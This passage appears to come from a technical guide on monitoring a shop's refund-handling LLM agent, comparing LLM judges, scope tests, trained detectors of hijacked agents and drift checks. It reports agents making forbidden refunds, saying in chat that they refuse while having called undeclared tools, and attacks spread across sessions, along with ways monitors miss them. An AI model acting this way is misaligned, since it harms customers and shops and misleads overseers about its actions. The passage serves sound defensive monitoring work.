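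The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, repeated its verdict in 98.2% of conversations but matched the benchmark label in only 56.2%, so a judge's consistency does not show that its verdicts are correct. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations labeled as failures in the benchmark.

To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations. The judges in this table read them in full:

| Method | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
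|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| Change expected or not | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |

The simple check scored perfectly on forbidden changes because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, which is exactly what the check tests. The middle column is a fairer comparison. It shows that the check missed more than half of the errors, mostly cases where the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The stronger judge caught more errors, but when it had the policy, it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

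The two annotators also had trouble judging whether the agent had followed the policy. They agreed in 65% of cases, and in 74% after they clarified the criterion. None of the four methods matched their final labels on this question better than always answering "compliant". One annotator was Im and the other a colleague, so outsiders might have agreed less.

Labeling errors can make an accurate monitor appear to raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test conversations contain a forbidden refund, and the judge labeling them wrongly marks 45 of those 50 as acceptable. A monitor that flags all 50 and nothing else would appear to have 45 false alarms in 995 acceptable conversations, a rate of 4.5%. The shop might then raise the threshold until the monitor missed most of those refunds. For rules about money, the label should come from the payment record and the customer's recorded agreement.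 For questions of judgment, the shop needs at least two reviewers and should report how often they disagree.

Im also tested a safeguard that had GPT-4.1-mini check each change before the agent made it. Without it, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding it did not reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount. In one trace, the safeguard kept rejecting a legitimate order change because it received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. A test that gives the monitor the full record would miss this fault, so replays should use exactly the input that the monitor receives in production.

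### Comparing replies with tool calls

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that tests whether an agent stays within the abilities it declares. It sends the agent requests inside its declared scope, requests clearly outside it, and near misses. For a weather agent, an in-scope request could be for today's weather in Paris, an out-of-scope request could be to schedule a meeting, and a near miss could be a question about last winter's snowfall in Boston. An LLM judge scores the reply, and a separate check examines which tools the agent called, since an agent can politely refuse a request and still take the forbidden action.

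In one failure, the agent replied that it could only help with weather questions, but the trace showed that it had called undeclared tools first. A judge that read only the reply would have given it a high score. In the opposite failure, the agent answers a weather question from memory without calling the weather tool. AgentTrust sets the whole trust score to zero if the agent calls an undeclared tool in any test, and halves a test's score if the agent uses a declared tool for a request outside its scope.

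The refund agent can fail by refusing a refund in the chat after it has already called the refund tool, or by promising one that it never requested. A good near-miss test case would be a customer who asks for a refund because the kettle is now cheaper elsewhere.

Red Hat reports that violations cluster at near misses but publishes no rates. AgentTrust tests single exchanges, so it can't detect an agent that gives in after ten messages of pressure. It also determines which tools are normal from in-scope requests, which may never require a legitimate but rarely used tool.

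### What to retest after a change

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The agent's model | a fresh sample of attacks, the false alarm rate and the reference distribution |
| The agent's instructions | fixed test conversations and the reference distribution |
| A tool | the clauses and event names that refer to it, any trained detector and the reference distribution |
| The monitor's rules | the frozen cases, then shadow mode |
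| The LLM judge | the human-graded anchor items |

The automaton could replay runs from four models, which suggests that the usual order of steps may stay the same when the model changes, even if the alarm threshold no longer works.

A trained detector can become much less accurate when an agent uses tools the detector hasn't seen. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) trained detectors on tool calls and then hid a growing share of the tool names. When every tool was familiar, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.936 and flagged 4.5% of acceptable runs. When none were familiar, its AUROC fell to 0.674 and it flagged 73.7% of acceptable runs. A simpler model that ignored tool names had an AUROC of 0.830 however many names were hidden. Hiding some names during training kept the network's false-alarm rate between 5% and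 7%.

None of the trained detectors ranked runs from a second benchmark better than chance. A prompted LLM without that training reached an AUROC of 0.93 there, but with an open-weight model, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real if 2% of runs contained an attack. A shop that adds a sixth tool to its agent faces a much smaller change than a new benchmark, but it should still recheck the threshold on its own traffic.

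To test the agent itself, Red Hat recommends a fixed set of requests with the expected tool calls. The shop would run each request eight times a night and require, for example, 85% correct, which means at least seven of eight. This is a weak test on any single night. An agent that chooses the right tool only 75% of the time would pass on 37% of nights, and one that is right 95% of the time would fail on 6%. Pooling several nights' results makes the test more reliable. For a hard rule, even one failure in eight needs an explanation.

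The shop has to rebuild the reference distribution when a legitimate change alters the usual mix of calls. If a new store-credit tool takes 10% of calls and the other tools keep their relative proportions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the old reference is about 0.05 bits. For a window of 200 calls, that is roughly five times the level that random variation exceeds 5% of the time, so the monitor would keep raising false alarms.

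When the model or its instructions change, the operator first has to find out whether the agent's overall behavior has changed too. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each run to a list of numbers that describe the agent's behavior, such as its pattern of tool use. It then uses Hotelling's T² test to check whether the lists from two groups of runs differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, people have to decide whether the new behavior is acceptable before it becomes the reference.

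### Changes that no single conversation reveals

Some violations appear only when the monitor combines data from several conversations. Suppose five customer accounts each receive 290 euros in refunds in a month. Each stays within the 300-euro budget, but if all the money goes to the same card, one person may have collected 1,450 euros. The monitor can detect this only if it also adds up refunds by card.

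Giving an LLM more history doesn't reliably help it catch attacks spread over many sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested 26 such attacks. A judge that read each session separately caught 14. One that read the full log of 20 to 40 sessions caught 13, including five that the first judge had missed, but it missed six that the first had caught. A reader given a small selection from the log caught 19, and all three together caught 21. A long log can make a few suspicious events hard to spot among ordinary ones, so checks across sessions should supplement checks of each session, not replace them.

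*VIGIL: A Reflective Runtime for Self-Healing LLM Agents* (Cruz, 2026) describes a system that monitors a whole fleet of agents. It shares only its name with the VIGIL of Li and colleagues, which checks rules within a run. Cruz's system scores each logged event with fixed code, stores the scores across sessions and gradually reduces the weight of old ones. It then summarizes the fleet's strengths and recurring failures, and an LLM proposes code changes.

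In a test with 20 agents over seven episodes, the monitor was the only one of four systems to detect kinds of failure that nobody had defined beforehand. It detected them in the fourth episode. A system that reacted to missed service targets failed to detect drift for five episodes. None of the four raised a false alarm. The test is small, and its identical results over three repetitions are weak evidence of reliability, because fixed code always handles the same events the same way.

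If the shop updates its reference distribution too often, the monitor can miss slow changes. Suppose the share of conversations with a refund starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. With 70,000 conversations a week, chance alone often produces a difference that large between two weeks, so a monitor that compares each week with the last would probably miss the rise even when the share reached 9%. A monitor that compares each week with the original reference week would show a clear difference after about four weeks. The shop should therefore keep its old reference distributions when it adds new ones, and compare current behavior with both.
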